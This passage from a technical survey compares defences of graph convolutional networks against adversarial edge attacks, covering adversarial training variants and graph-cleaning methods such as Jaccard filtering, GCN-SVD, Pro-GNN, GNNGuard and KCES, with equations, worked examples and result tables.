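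| Metattack | global | gradient through training | one training run per edit | poisoning on small graphs |
| PGD | either | probabilities for all pairs | a value for every pair, over many steps | small graphs, adaptive attacks |
| PR-BCD | either | probabilities for random blocks | block size times number of steps | large graphs, adaptive attacks |
| SGA | targeted | gradient within a subgraph | size of the subgraph | large graphs |
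| GOttack | targeted | surrogate loss on selected edges | scoring fewer edges than Nettack | a faster alternative to Nettack on homophilous graphs |
| L1D-RND | targeted | random sample, then degree or features | almost none | a baseline for every targeted test |

For a targeted test on Cora or Citeseer, Nettack is still the best default. It had the best average rank on the homophilous graphs and runs fast enough on graphs of that size. FGA is a sensible second attack because it takes very little compute and still works on heterophilous graphs, where PR-BCD should be used as well. On a graph as large as OGB-arXiv, the realistic choices are SGA for individual targets and PR-BCD for accuracy over the whole test set. A global test also needs a baseline, and random edges between nodes of different classes are sufficient.

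## Defences that change how the classifier is trained

Some defences change only the training, not the graph or the GCN's architecture. Most are forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered graphs so that it learns to classify nodes correctly despite the alterations. They differ mainly in how much effort goes into choosing the alterations.

### Random edge dropping

In 2018, Dai and colleagues proposed the method that needs the least computation, alongside their attacks. At each training step, the defender deletes random edges from the whole graph, computes the GCN's output on the remaining graph and updates the weights as usual.

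This resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches off random hidden values during training. But deleting an edge also lowers the degree of the nodes at both ends, which changes the weights of their other edges. In the worked example with nine neighbours, deleting one neighbour's edge raises the weight of each of the others from 0.224 to 0.236.

Dai and colleagues tested edge dropping against attacks that could delete one edge within two hops of the target. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, before and after the RL-S2V attack.

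| Graph | Ordinary training | Loss | Edge dropping | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 71.6 → 62.7 | 8.9 | 71.3 → 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Cora | 81.0 → 71.2 | 9.8 | 81.7 → 72.8 | 8.9 |
| PubMed | 79.9 → 72.8 | 7.1 | 79.5 → 72.9 | 6.6 |

Edge dropping reduced the loss by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in a test that favoured it, because the attacker also deleted edges. Stronger attacks mostly add edges, but the training includes no added edges. A year later, Chen and colleagues tested edge dropping against FGA and Nettack and found an average defence rate between −2.9% and 3.5%.

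### Global adversarial training

Chen and colleagues wanted the GCN to train on the kind of edit that an attacker would actually make. Their global adversarial training (Global-AT) works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. For each training node, run an attack on the clean graph and record the one edit it selects: a pair of nodes $(i,j)$ and a value $\theta_{ij}$, which is 1 for an addition, −1 for a deletion and 0 for no change.
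3. Add up all these edits, starting from the clean adjacency matrix:

$$\hat{A}^{t}_{ij} = \hat{A}^{t-1}_{ij} + \theta_{ij}, \qquad \hat{A}^{0} = A$$

4. Train the GCN again on the final matrix.

Here $\hat{A}^t$ is the altered adjacency matrix after $t$ training nodes, before any normalisation. The defender can attack the training nodes because their classes are known, and hopes that what the GCN learns from the attacked nodes will also protect the test nodes.

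Chen and colleagues train on 267 nodes in Cora, nearly twice as many as Kipf and Welling, so Global-AT makes up to 267 edits to a graph of 5,429 links (4.9%). In Citeseer it makes up to 330 edits to 4,732 links (7.0%). In their version of Polblogs it makes only 121 edits to 19,090 links (0.6%), so the GCN retrains on almost the same graph.

Step 2 always attacks the clean graph, so the order of the nodes makes no difference, but each node's edits are chosen without regard to the others. If the attacks on training nodes $u$ and $v$ both add an edge between them, the printed formula gives an entry of 2, so an implementation should cap entries at 1 (and stop deletions at 0). At the speeds in the previous section, the attacks on Cora would take about two seconds with FGA and just under two minutes with Nettack.

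In the worked example, retraining can change the scores that the GCN extracts from the features, but not the weight of the hostile edge. The attack succeeds only if the added node's score is below about −0.69. If retraining raised that score from −1 to −0.6 without changing the others, the target's output would be 0.03 instead of −0.10. In practice the other scores will change too, and whether the target is classified correctly depends on how far each one moves.

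*GraphDefense* (2019) provides further evidence that chosen edits make better training material than random ones. It compared edge dropping with retraining on adversarial samples. In one set of tests on two graphs, the two methods gave similar accuracy after the attack, with 0.474 for edge dropping and 0.492 for retraining on the first graph, and 0.410 and 0.404 on the second. In another set, retraining gave much higher accuracy, at 0.554 against 0.374 and 0.552 against 0.452.

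### Target-label adversarial training

Sometimes the defender cares mostly about one class, such as the honest accounts in a fraud detection system. Target-label adversarial training (Target-AT) follows the same steps as Global-AT but attacks only the training nodes of that class. If Cora's seven classes were equal in size, Target-AT would make about 38 edits to its graph.

Target-AT had by far the highest defence rates against FGA in 2019, but it lowered clean accuracy on Cora and Citeseer. Chen and colleagues explain that the decision boundary moves to protect the chosen class, to the detriment of the others. Protecting all seven classes this way would take seven separately trained GCNs, and there is no obvious rule for choosing which one to use for a node of unknown class.

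### Smoothing distillation

Both kinds of adversarial training move the decision boundary, but Chen and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can look for new edits on the other side. Their remaining two methods use the clean graph and try to make the GCN's output less sensitive to small changes, partly to deny the attacker useful gradients (gradient masking).

Smoothing distillation trains two GCNs with the same architecture, one after the other. It uses a softmax with a temperature $\tau$, which divides every class score before the exponential:

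$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Class scores of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the value Chen and colleagues use, the same scores give 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

The first GCN trains at this temperature on the true labels. Its output probabilities for the training nodes then become soft labels, which record how plausible the other classes are as well as which class is most likely. The second GCN trains on both kinds of label at once, and runs at a temperature of 1 afterwards. Its loss is

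$$L_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{\tau^2+1} L_{\text{soft}} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1} L$$

where $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the cross-entropy with the soft labels.

With $\tau = 10$, the soft term gets a weight of 1/101, or about 1%, and the ordinary loss gets 100/101. The soft term's influence is smaller still, because dividing the scores by 10 inside the softmax also divides the term's gradient by 10. Distillation normally multiplies the soft term by $\tau^2$ instead, to make up for its small gradients.

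If the printed weights are right, the second GCN should be almost the same as one trained in the ordinary way. Yet Chen and colleagues found that smoothing distillation noticeably hurt clean accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, which is surprising for a term with so little weight. They may have used the two weights the other way round in the experiments. Anyone who reimplements the method should probably try both versions and state which one produced the reported score.

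### The smoothing cross-entropy loss

The fourth method needs only one GCN and changes only the labels in its loss:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_{l}\sum_{k=1}^{|F|} \hat{Y}_{lk} \ln Z_{lk}, \qquad \hat{Y}_{lk} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class of node } l \\ 1/|F| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of classes. Ordinary cross-entropy would have 0 in place of $1/|F|$. These labels look like probabilities, but they add up to more than one:

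$$1 + \frac{|F|-1}{|F|} = 2 - \frac{1}{|F|}$$

For the seven classes of Cora, the sum is 13/7 (about 1.86). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, with 7/13 (0.538) for the true class and 1/13 (0.077) for each of the other six. The division matters because softmax outputs must add up to one, and the loss is lowest when they equal the normalised labels. A GCN that fits its training data perfectly would therefore be only 54% confident in the correct classes. With the two classes of Polblogs, it would be 67% confident.

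This is heavy smoothing. Label smoothing usually takes a fraction of the label's weight, often 10%, and spreads it evenly over all classes. That fraction would have to be 54% to give 7/13 and 1/13.

Lower confidence doesn't by itself make a prediction more robust. Halving every score in the worked example changes the output after the attack from −0.10 to −0.05, which is still wrong. The smoothing loss can help because it limits extreme scores in particular, and the nodes with those scores are the ones an attacker would most like to connect to the target. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the true class and the rest grows, but the smoothed version is lowest when the gap is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, so training pushes larger gaps back down.

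Chen and colleagues also combined the smoothing loss, smoothing distillation and Global-AT into one defence, Ensemble. The journal version of their work is *Smoothing Adversarial Training for GNN* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) has a similar title but describes a different method, which constructs its perturbations from the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its matrix).

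### Attacking the classifier at every training step

Global-AT computes its edits once, against a GCN that the defender then discards. The retrained GCN has different weights and so, quite possibly, different weak points. The more thorough approach is to keep attacking the classifier while it trains. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write this as a min-max problem:

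$$\min_{\theta} \max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(A')_i, y_i\right)$$

The inner part finds the altered graph $A'$ on which the classifier $f_\theta$ does worst over the $m$ labelled nodes, choosing from the set $\mathcal{B}(A)$ that the budget allows. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to do as well as possible on that graph. No one can solve this exactly, so training alternates between the two parts. Each round consists of an attack on the current classifier and one training step on the resulting graph, which is then discarded. After ten initial steps on the clean graph, Gosch and colleagues run 20 attack steps for every training step.

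*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper that introduced PGD attacks on graphs, applied adversarial training to GCNs and reported gains in robustness. Gosch and colleagues later showed that most of those gains did not come from the adversarial training.

### The problem with visible test nodes

Transductive training gives the defender the whole clean graph, test nodes included. In an evasion attack, the only thing that changes afterwards is what the attacker changes. A defender could therefore store the clean graph and, whenever an altered graph arrives, classify the stored one instead:

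$$\tilde{f}(A') = f(A)$$

This defence is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy, but it is useless in practice because it would also ignore legitimate changes to the graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that it is an optimal solution to the transductive min-max problem. A good score in this setting therefore does not prove that a classifier could resist attacks on nodes it has not seen.

Real classifiers don't store the graph, but they can get a similar benefit from self-training. In self-training, a first GCN trains on the clean graph and predicts the classes of all unlabelled nodes. A second GCN then trains on these predictions as if they were true labels. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second GCN learns the class that the first predicted for each test node before any attack.

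Gosch and colleagues measured the effects of self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, using PGD attacks that changed 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training on its own could make the GCN less robust than ordinary training did. To show the flaw at its most extreme, they then trained a more flexible network, GPRGNN, with a training budget as large as the number of edges. Its accuracy hardly changed however many edges the attacker altered, because it had memorised which features went with which predicted class.

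Gosch and colleagues list the 2021 paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues among the transductive studies. The four 2019 methods use labels and soft labels for the training nodes only, so self-training can't explain their scores. But the test nodes were still part of the graph, so none of those scores measures protection for new nodes. The objection also applies mainly to evasion, because in a poisoning attack the defender has no clean copy of the graph to memorise.

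### Local budgets and flexible propagation

To avoid the problem, Gosch and colleagues train inductively. They remove the validation and test nodes from the training graph and add them back only for evaluation. They also change the attack and the classifier.

The attack also needs a limit for each node, because a global budget is very large relative to a single node's neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues put a 5% budget on Cora-ML at 798 changes (about 400 if each undirected edge counts once), while most nodes have fewer than three edges. A global attack can therefore replace a node's entire neighbourhood, after which its original class may no longer be correct. Their attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD with a local budget for every node, usually half its degree, rounded down. It considers candidate edits from most to least promising and accepts each one only if it fits the global budget and the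 local budgets of both nodes. Nodes with a single edge have a local budget of zero, so LR-BCD cannot attack them directly, although they are among the easiest targets for a one-edge attack.

The classifier needs to change because a GCN can't adjust how much its neighbours count. GPRGNN can. It first computes a matrix $H$ from each node's own features and then combines the results of up to ten propagation steps:

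$$Z = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is again the normalised adjacency matrix. Training sets the coefficients $\gamma_k$ along with the other weights. If only $\gamma_0$ differs from zero, the network ignores the edges altogether. GPRGNN came close to this when Gosch and colleagues trained it on a small social network without local budgets. With local budgets it became robust and still made use of the edges.

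The table shows percentage accuracy on Citeseer under LR-BCD attacks computed against each classifier itself. The percentages in the headings are the attacker's budget as a share of the test nodes' edges.

| Classifier | Training | Clean | 10% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| GCN | adversarial | 71.8 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
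| GPRGNN | adversarial | 73.7 | 70.4 | 70.1 |

Adversarial training helps an ordinary GCN here by 10.9 points at the larger budget, but it helps GPRGNN by 19.3. On Cora, the architecture matters more than the training. At the same budget, the GCN scores 47.9%, GPRGNN with ordinary training 61.7% and GPRGNN with adversarial training 70.0%. Adversarially trained GPRGNN therefore scores 22 points higher than the GCN, but nearly 14 of those points come from replacing the GCN, not from adversarial training.

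The gains are less certain on the heterophilous graph Squirrel. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the larger attack from 28.4% to 33.8%, but the standard errors are 5.1 and 3.7 points, and clean accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.8%. The method does scale well. On OGB-arXiv it took about ten seconds per training step and needed less than 20 GB of memory, whereas the 2019 method would have needed several terabytes.

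### AT-GSE: altering the graph through its singular values

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, keep the inductive set-up but generate the training graphs differently. They noticed that attacks tend to increase the singular values of the adjacency matrix, numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They define the graph subspace energy (GSE) as the sum of the singular values within a chosen range:

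$$\operatorname{GSE} = \sigma_a + \sigma_{a+1} + \cdots + \sigma_b$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the $a$-th largest singular value, and the defender sets $a$ and $b$ as fractions of the number of nodes. The method, AT-GSE, adds this energy to the quantity that the inner attack maximises. In each round it moves the adjacency matrix in the direction that raises the loss, adds a constant to the singular values in the range, discards the smallest singular values, and trains the classifier on the result. The result is generally a dense matrix of fractional weights, which an attacker who can only change whole edges could not produce.

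Computing all the singular values takes 3.9 seconds per training step for a random graph of 1,000 nodes. Liu and colleagues offer two faster approximations, RndSVD (0.1 seconds) and Nyström (0.05 seconds). The next table gives GPRGNN's percentage accuracy on Cora with 25% of the edges changed.

| Training | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, with LR-BCD | 81.3 | 69.6 | 67.6 |
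| RndGSE | 80.8 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| AT-GSE, exact | 83.4 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| AT-GSE, RndSVD | 85.4 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| AT-GSE, Nyström | 84.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 |

RndGSE is a simple baseline that makes random changes to the graph several times and trains on the version with the highest energy. It does better than training against LR-BCD, even when the test attack is LR-BCD, and in that test it does almost as well as AT-GSE. The energy seems to be a useful guide to which graphs to train on, and most of the robustness to LR-BCD doesn't depend on AT-GSE's more elaborate optimisation.

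The advantage over ordinary adversarial training is smaller on larger graphs. On WikiCS, a graph of 10,311 Wikipedia articles, the Nyström version has better clean accuracy than GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD (78.6% versus 73.9%). But when 25% of the edges are changed, its accuracy is slightly lower under both LR-BCD (61.5% versus 61.9%) and PR-BCD (61.5% versus 63.4%).

Some of the baseline accuracies are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report the clean accuracy of GPRGNN with ordinary training on Citeseer as 74.4% in one comparison and 63.6% in another, with 76.5% for AT-GSE both times. The improvement from AT-GSE is about 2 points or 13, depending on which baseline figure is right. Under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, an ordinary GCN has an accuracy of 59.9% on Cora in Liu and colleagues' tests but 47.9% in Gosch and colleagues'. The attack and the nominal budget are the same, so some other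 part of the set-up must differ, and accuracies from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### One altered graph for all nodes, or one for each

In image classification, adversarial training can alter each picture separately. The nodes of a graph share edges, so a change near one node can also affect the predictions for others, as *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The training objective of Gosch and colleagues therefore uses a single altered graph, chosen to worsen the predictions for the training nodes as a group.

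*AdvSynGNN* (2026) takes the worst case for each node separately and then averages:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \ell\left(f_\theta(\hat{A} + \delta; x), y\right)\right]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a node's features and class, and $\delta$ is a change to the adjacency matrix. For the same set of permitted changes, this is the more demanding objective, because the graph that is worst for one node need not be worst for another. It also fits targeted attacks better, since a targeted attacker needs to fool only one node. But the set $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the changes that a separate generator network can produce, so the objective says nothing about edits outside the generator's range.

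Other methods with similar names perturb the features and leave the edges unchanged. *Robust Optimization As Data Augmentation for Large Scale Graphs* (2022) does this to improve accuracy on unseen nodes rather than to resist changes to edges.

### Why robustness in training may not carry over

A classifier can resist attacks on its training nodes and still fail on test nodes, a problem known as robust overfitting. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived an upper bound on the expected difference between the two losses under attack. For a GCN with a normalised adjacency matrix and attacks on edges, the bound grows in proportion to

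$$(\eta K C_G)^S \left( \frac{2\alpha_g \epsilon_A}{d_{\min}+1} + \frac{K C_G}{n} \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ the number of layers, $S$ the number of training steps, $n$ the number of training nodes, $\epsilon_A$ the attack budget and $d_{\min}$ the lowest degree in the graph. The constant $\alpha_g$ measures how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the graph. $C_G$ collects several other constants, including the size of the normalised adjacency matrix raised to a power that grows quickly with depth: 4 for two layers, 8 for three and 13 for four.

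Adding training nodes shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, so under attack the bound doesn't go to zero however many labels the defender has. A higher minimum degree shrinks the first term, which agrees with the earlier finding that nodes with few edges are fragile. This doesn't help on citation graphs, where many nodes have only one edge.

The bound is far too loose to predict an actual gap. If $\eta K C_G$ is 1.5, for example, 200 training steps give a factor of about $10^{35}$. The bound is useful only for predicting which choices should make the gap larger or smaller, and the experiments broadly agree with those predictions. Cao and colleagues mostly tested attacks on features and reported edge attacks in an appendix. The gap was largest when the adjacency matrix wasn't normalised, tended to grow with the number of layers, and was smaller when training penalised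 large weights. It also grew with the number of training steps before levelling off.

The standard GCN already has two layers and a normalised matrix, so a defender can mainly adjust the penalty on large weights and the length of training. Gosch and colleagues attack the validation nodes throughout training, and stop training once the loss on those nodes under attack has not improved for 200 steps.

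## Defences that change the graph or the way neighbours are combined

Another large group of defences tries to delete hostile edges or reduce their weight, which adversarial training does not do. Most of these defences rely on some property that separates hostile edges from genuine ones, so they work only if the attacker's edges have that property.

### Jaccard filtering

Wu and colleagues started from an experiment in which the GCN learned a weight for every edge. They attacked one node of Cora-ML with Nettack, and an ordinary GCN retrained on the altered graph misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. A GCN with learnable edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges between the target and nodes that shared no words with it had low weights after training.

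They then replaced the learned weights with a simple rule, which is to delete edges between dissimilar nodes before training. For documents, they measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of the two:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|}$$

where $F_u$ is the set of words in document $u$. Take these two documents:

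- $F_u$ = {graph, network, node, edge, attack}
- $F_v$ = {protein, cell, enzyme, network}

The two nodes share one word out of eight, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 1/8 = 0.125$. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 deletes the edge between them, and one with a threshold of 0.1 keeps it.

Documents joined by a genuine edge often have low similarity. The neighbour that Nettack disconnected from node 200 had a similarity to it of only 0.113. Wu and colleagues therefore delete only edges with a similarity of exactly 0. An attacker who knows this rule can easily evade the filter by picking nodes that share a word with the target. If two documents have 20 words each and share one, their similarity is $1/39$, or about 0.026.

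The filter can't restore edges that the attacker has deleted, and it will delete some genuine ones. Neither limitation matters much in the worked example, where the GCN classifies the one-neighbour target correctly once the hostile edge is gone, even if the filter also deletes the edge to the target's genuine neighbour.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 targets per graph, retraining the GCN after each attack. The attacks were Nettack, two gradient attacks adapted from image classification, and their own improved version of one of the gradient attacks. The filter raised accuracy on the targets from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 77.5% on Cora-ML, and from at most 5% to between 77.5% and 82.5% on Citeseer. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, although this comparison excludes runs with unusually low accuracy. Checking each edge once added 7.5 seconds to training on Cora-ML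 and 3.8 seconds on Citeseer.

### GCN-SVD: low-rank approximation

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, look for hostile edges in the overall pattern of the graph. Their method, GCN-SVD, breaks the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

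Here $\sigma_i$ is again the $i$-th largest singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors. The method does the same to the feature matrix. Large singular values tend to come from communities of densely connected nodes, and small singular values (the high-frequency part of the spectrum) tend to come from irregular edges.

Suppose a graph consists of two groups of ten nodes, and each node has edges only to itself and to every other node in its group. The adjacency matrix has two non-zero singular values, both equal to 10. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups, the two large values become 10.1 and 9.9, and two small ones appear, both about 0.9. Rebuilding the matrix from only the two largest values reduces the weight of the attacker's edge from 1 to 0.19, while the genuine edges stay within 1% of their original weight.

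The low-rank approximation assumes that real attacks mostly affect the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) reports that this is true of Nettack and Metattack. But genuine edges also contribute to these values, so the approximation can lower accuracy on clean graphs. The approximated matrix is also dense. For PubMed, it can have up to 389 million non-zero entries, compared with about 89,000 in the original adjacency matrix.

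### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the classifier together

The survey by Jin and colleagues points out that preprocessing takes no account of training and may delete useful edges. Pro-GNN, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, instead learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ at the same time as the GCN's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\; \|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda \operatorname{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X) + \gamma L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S)$$

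The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph that the defender received. The second is the sum of the absolute entries of $S$, which favours few edges, and the third is the sum of its singular values, which favours low rank. In the fourth term, $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from $S$ and its degrees, and the term grows when edges join nodes with different features. The last is the usual classification loss. Training repeats these steps:

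1. Move $S$ a small step in the direction that reduces the first, fourth and fifth terms.
2. Subtract a small constant from every singular value, stopping at zero.
3. Subtract a small constant from the size of every entry, stopping at zero.
4. Make $S$ symmetric and limit its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Train the GCN on $S$ for a few steps.

In the example with two groups, subtracting 1 from every singular value would remove the two small ones and shrink the large ones by only about a tenth. The second step requires a singular value decomposition each time, which makes Pro-GNN very slow.

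Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against Nettack, Metattack and randomly added edges, always retraining on the altered graph. The table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The "No edges" column is for a GCN that uses only each node's own features.

| Graph | GCN | No edges | Jaccard filtering | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |
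| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 |
| PubMed | 75.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 51.8 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 |

On all three citation graphs, ignoring the edges altogether worked slightly better than Jaccard filtering and clearly better than GCN-SVD, except on PubMed, where the gap to GCN-SVD is 1.4 points. Only Pro-GNN beat it. Even Pro-GNN relies heavily on the features, because without the feature term its accuracy on Cora falls to 56.5%. (The Polblogs result also excludes this term, since that graph has no features.)

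Ignoring the edges is only attractive when the attack is this large. With 5% of the edges changed, the undefended GCN still scored 76.6% on Cora. But comparing a defence with a model that ignores the edges takes almost no effort, and a defence that can't beat that model is not making good use of the graph.

### GNNGuard: weighting neighbours by cosine similarity

The methods so far produce a new graph and then run an ordinary GCN on it. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, change the weights inside the network. In each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current values of two connected nodes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a node with $n$ neighbours of non-zero similarity, the weights are

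$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $u$. A small learned function then looks at the weights in both directions and drops the edge if its output falls below a threshold. Finally, GNNGuard mixes the new weights with those of the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly.

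Suppose the one-neighbour target has a similarity of 0.5 with its genuine neighbour and 0.1 with the hostile node. Its own weight is 0.333, its neighbour's 0.556 and the hostile node's 0.111. With these weights instead of the GCN's, the output after the attack is

$$0.333 \cdot 0.2 + 0.556 \cdot 0.4 - 0.111 \cdot 1 \approx 0.18$$

so the classification stays correct even if GNNGuard doesn't drop the edge. If the attacker finds a node that is just as similar to the target as the genuine neighbour, all three weights are 0.333 and the output is −0.13.

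Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard in poisoning attacks with Nettack, both direct and through neighbours, and with Metattack. The direct attack could make as many edits as the target had edges. GNNGuard raised the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 25.0% to 70.5% on Cora, and from 23.5% to 42.5% on OGB-arXiv. Without the pruning step, accuracy on OGB-arXiv was 35.0%, so much of the gain there comes from the weights alone. Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard made almost no difference when the attack changed 5% of the edges (77.6% versus 77.1%), but it improved accuracy greatly at 25% (72.9% versus 53.1%).

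One defence for heterophilous graphs replaces each node's features with counts of the node's positions in small patterns of edges. This raised the GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5% on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes. The classes in those graphs depend on the kind of position that the counts measure, so this test was easier than one on a real heterophilous graph would be.

### RGCN: Gaussian representations

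Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, represent each hidden value by a Gaussian distribution. They expect an unusual edge, such as one between two communities, to produce a high variance. Their model, RGCN, gives a value with variance $\sigma^2$ the weight $e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}$ when it combines neighbours. With $\gamma = 1$, a variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and a variance of 2 gives 0.14.

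RGCN's weakness is that a hostile neighbour need not have a high variance. An ordinary document on another topic looks normal on its own and becomes harmful only when the attacker connects it to the target. In later tests under the direct Nettack attack on Cora, Zhang and Zitnik measured 21.5% for RGCN and 25.0% for the undefended GCN. They suggest that the Gaussian layer can't withstand so many hostile edges around a single node. With 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, Jin and colleagues found RGCN 3 points better than the GCN on Cora but 7.5 points worse on PubMed.

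### Soft-Median and RUNG: limiting the pull of outliers

A median is much less sensitive to one extreme neighbour than the GCN's weighted sum is. For the values 0.2, 0.4 and −1 from the worked example, the mean is −0.13 and the median is 0.2. But an ordinary median passes on only the middle value, and training works better when every neighbour contributes something. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, the paper that introduced PR-BCD, therefore proposed Soft-Median, a weighted mean in which values far from the median count for less:

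$$w_v = \frac{\exp(-\|x_v - m\|/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|x_j - m\|/T)}$$

Here $m$ is the median of each feature taken separately, and a lower $T$ brings the result closer to $m$. With $T = 0.5$, the hostile node gets a weight of about 5% and the output is 0.21.

Soft-Median needs no similarity threshold, but the genuine values must outnumber those the attacker adds. If the attacker connects the target to a second node with a score of −1, the median falls to −0.4 and the output to about −0.42. An attacker can easily outnumber the genuine values at a node with few edges, which is one reason to combine Soft-Median with graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that links each node to others further away. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested this combination under the name Soft-Median-GDC.

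RUNG, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes a step further. With a mean, a neighbour pulls harder the further its value is from the node's own. With a median-like rule, the pull stays constant, so a large number of hostile neighbours can still shift the result. RUNG reduces the pull as the distance $y$ grows and cuts it off completely at a limit $\gamma$. The weight of an edge is

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2y} - \dfrac{1}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

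where $y$ is the distance between the two nodes' current values, after scaling for degree. With $\gamma = 2$, an edge has a weight of 0.75 at a distance of 0.5, 0.25 at a distance of 1, and 0 from a distance of 2. RUNG recomputes these weights repeatedly as the values change. Like GNNGuard, it assumes that genuine neighbours have similar values.

### GRAND: training on random mixtures

GRAND doesn't try to identify hostile edges. As Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, each training step makes several copies of the feature matrix, sets random parts of each copy to zero and then mixes the rest over neighbourhoods of different sizes:

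$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k X'$$

where $X'$ is one of the altered copies. An ordinary neural network classifies every copy, and the loss penalises it when its predictions for the copies disagree.

Each neighbour's features are missing from some of the copies, so the network learns not to depend on any one neighbour. This should help if the attacker adds only a small share of what the target receives. However, the method does not reduce the weight of a hostile edge when the network makes its final predictions. It also takes more computation, because every copy needs several propagation steps.

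### KCES: pruning by kernel complexity

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, score an edge by how much its removal changes a measure of how hard the classes are to learn. Their method, KCES, works as follows:

1. Mix each node's features with its neighbours' in one propagation step, and scale each result to length 1. Call it $\tilde{x}_i$.
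2. Sort the nodes into clusters with k-means and use the clusters as provisional labels $\hat{y}$, so that the method needs no true labels.
3. Compute a similarity for every pair of nodes, with $c = \tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j$:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{2\pi}$$

4. Compute the graph kernel complexity, $\operatorname{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\hat{y}^{\top}H^{-1}\hat{y}$.
5. Score each edge by the absolute change in GKC when it is missing, and delete the fraction of edges with the highest scores.

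GKC appears in an upper bound on the test error of a simplified network. In a graph with two nodes, GKC is 4 if their mixed features have nothing in common ($c = 0$). An edge that raises $c$ to 0.5 lowers GKC to 3 if the nodes have the same label (1 and 1) and raises it to 6 if they have opposite labels (1 and −1). KCES scores an edge by the absolute change in GKC, so the helpful edge scores 1 and the harmful one scores 2. A very influential helpful edge can therefore also be listed for deletion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high scores in a clean graph don't necessarily indicate harmful edges.

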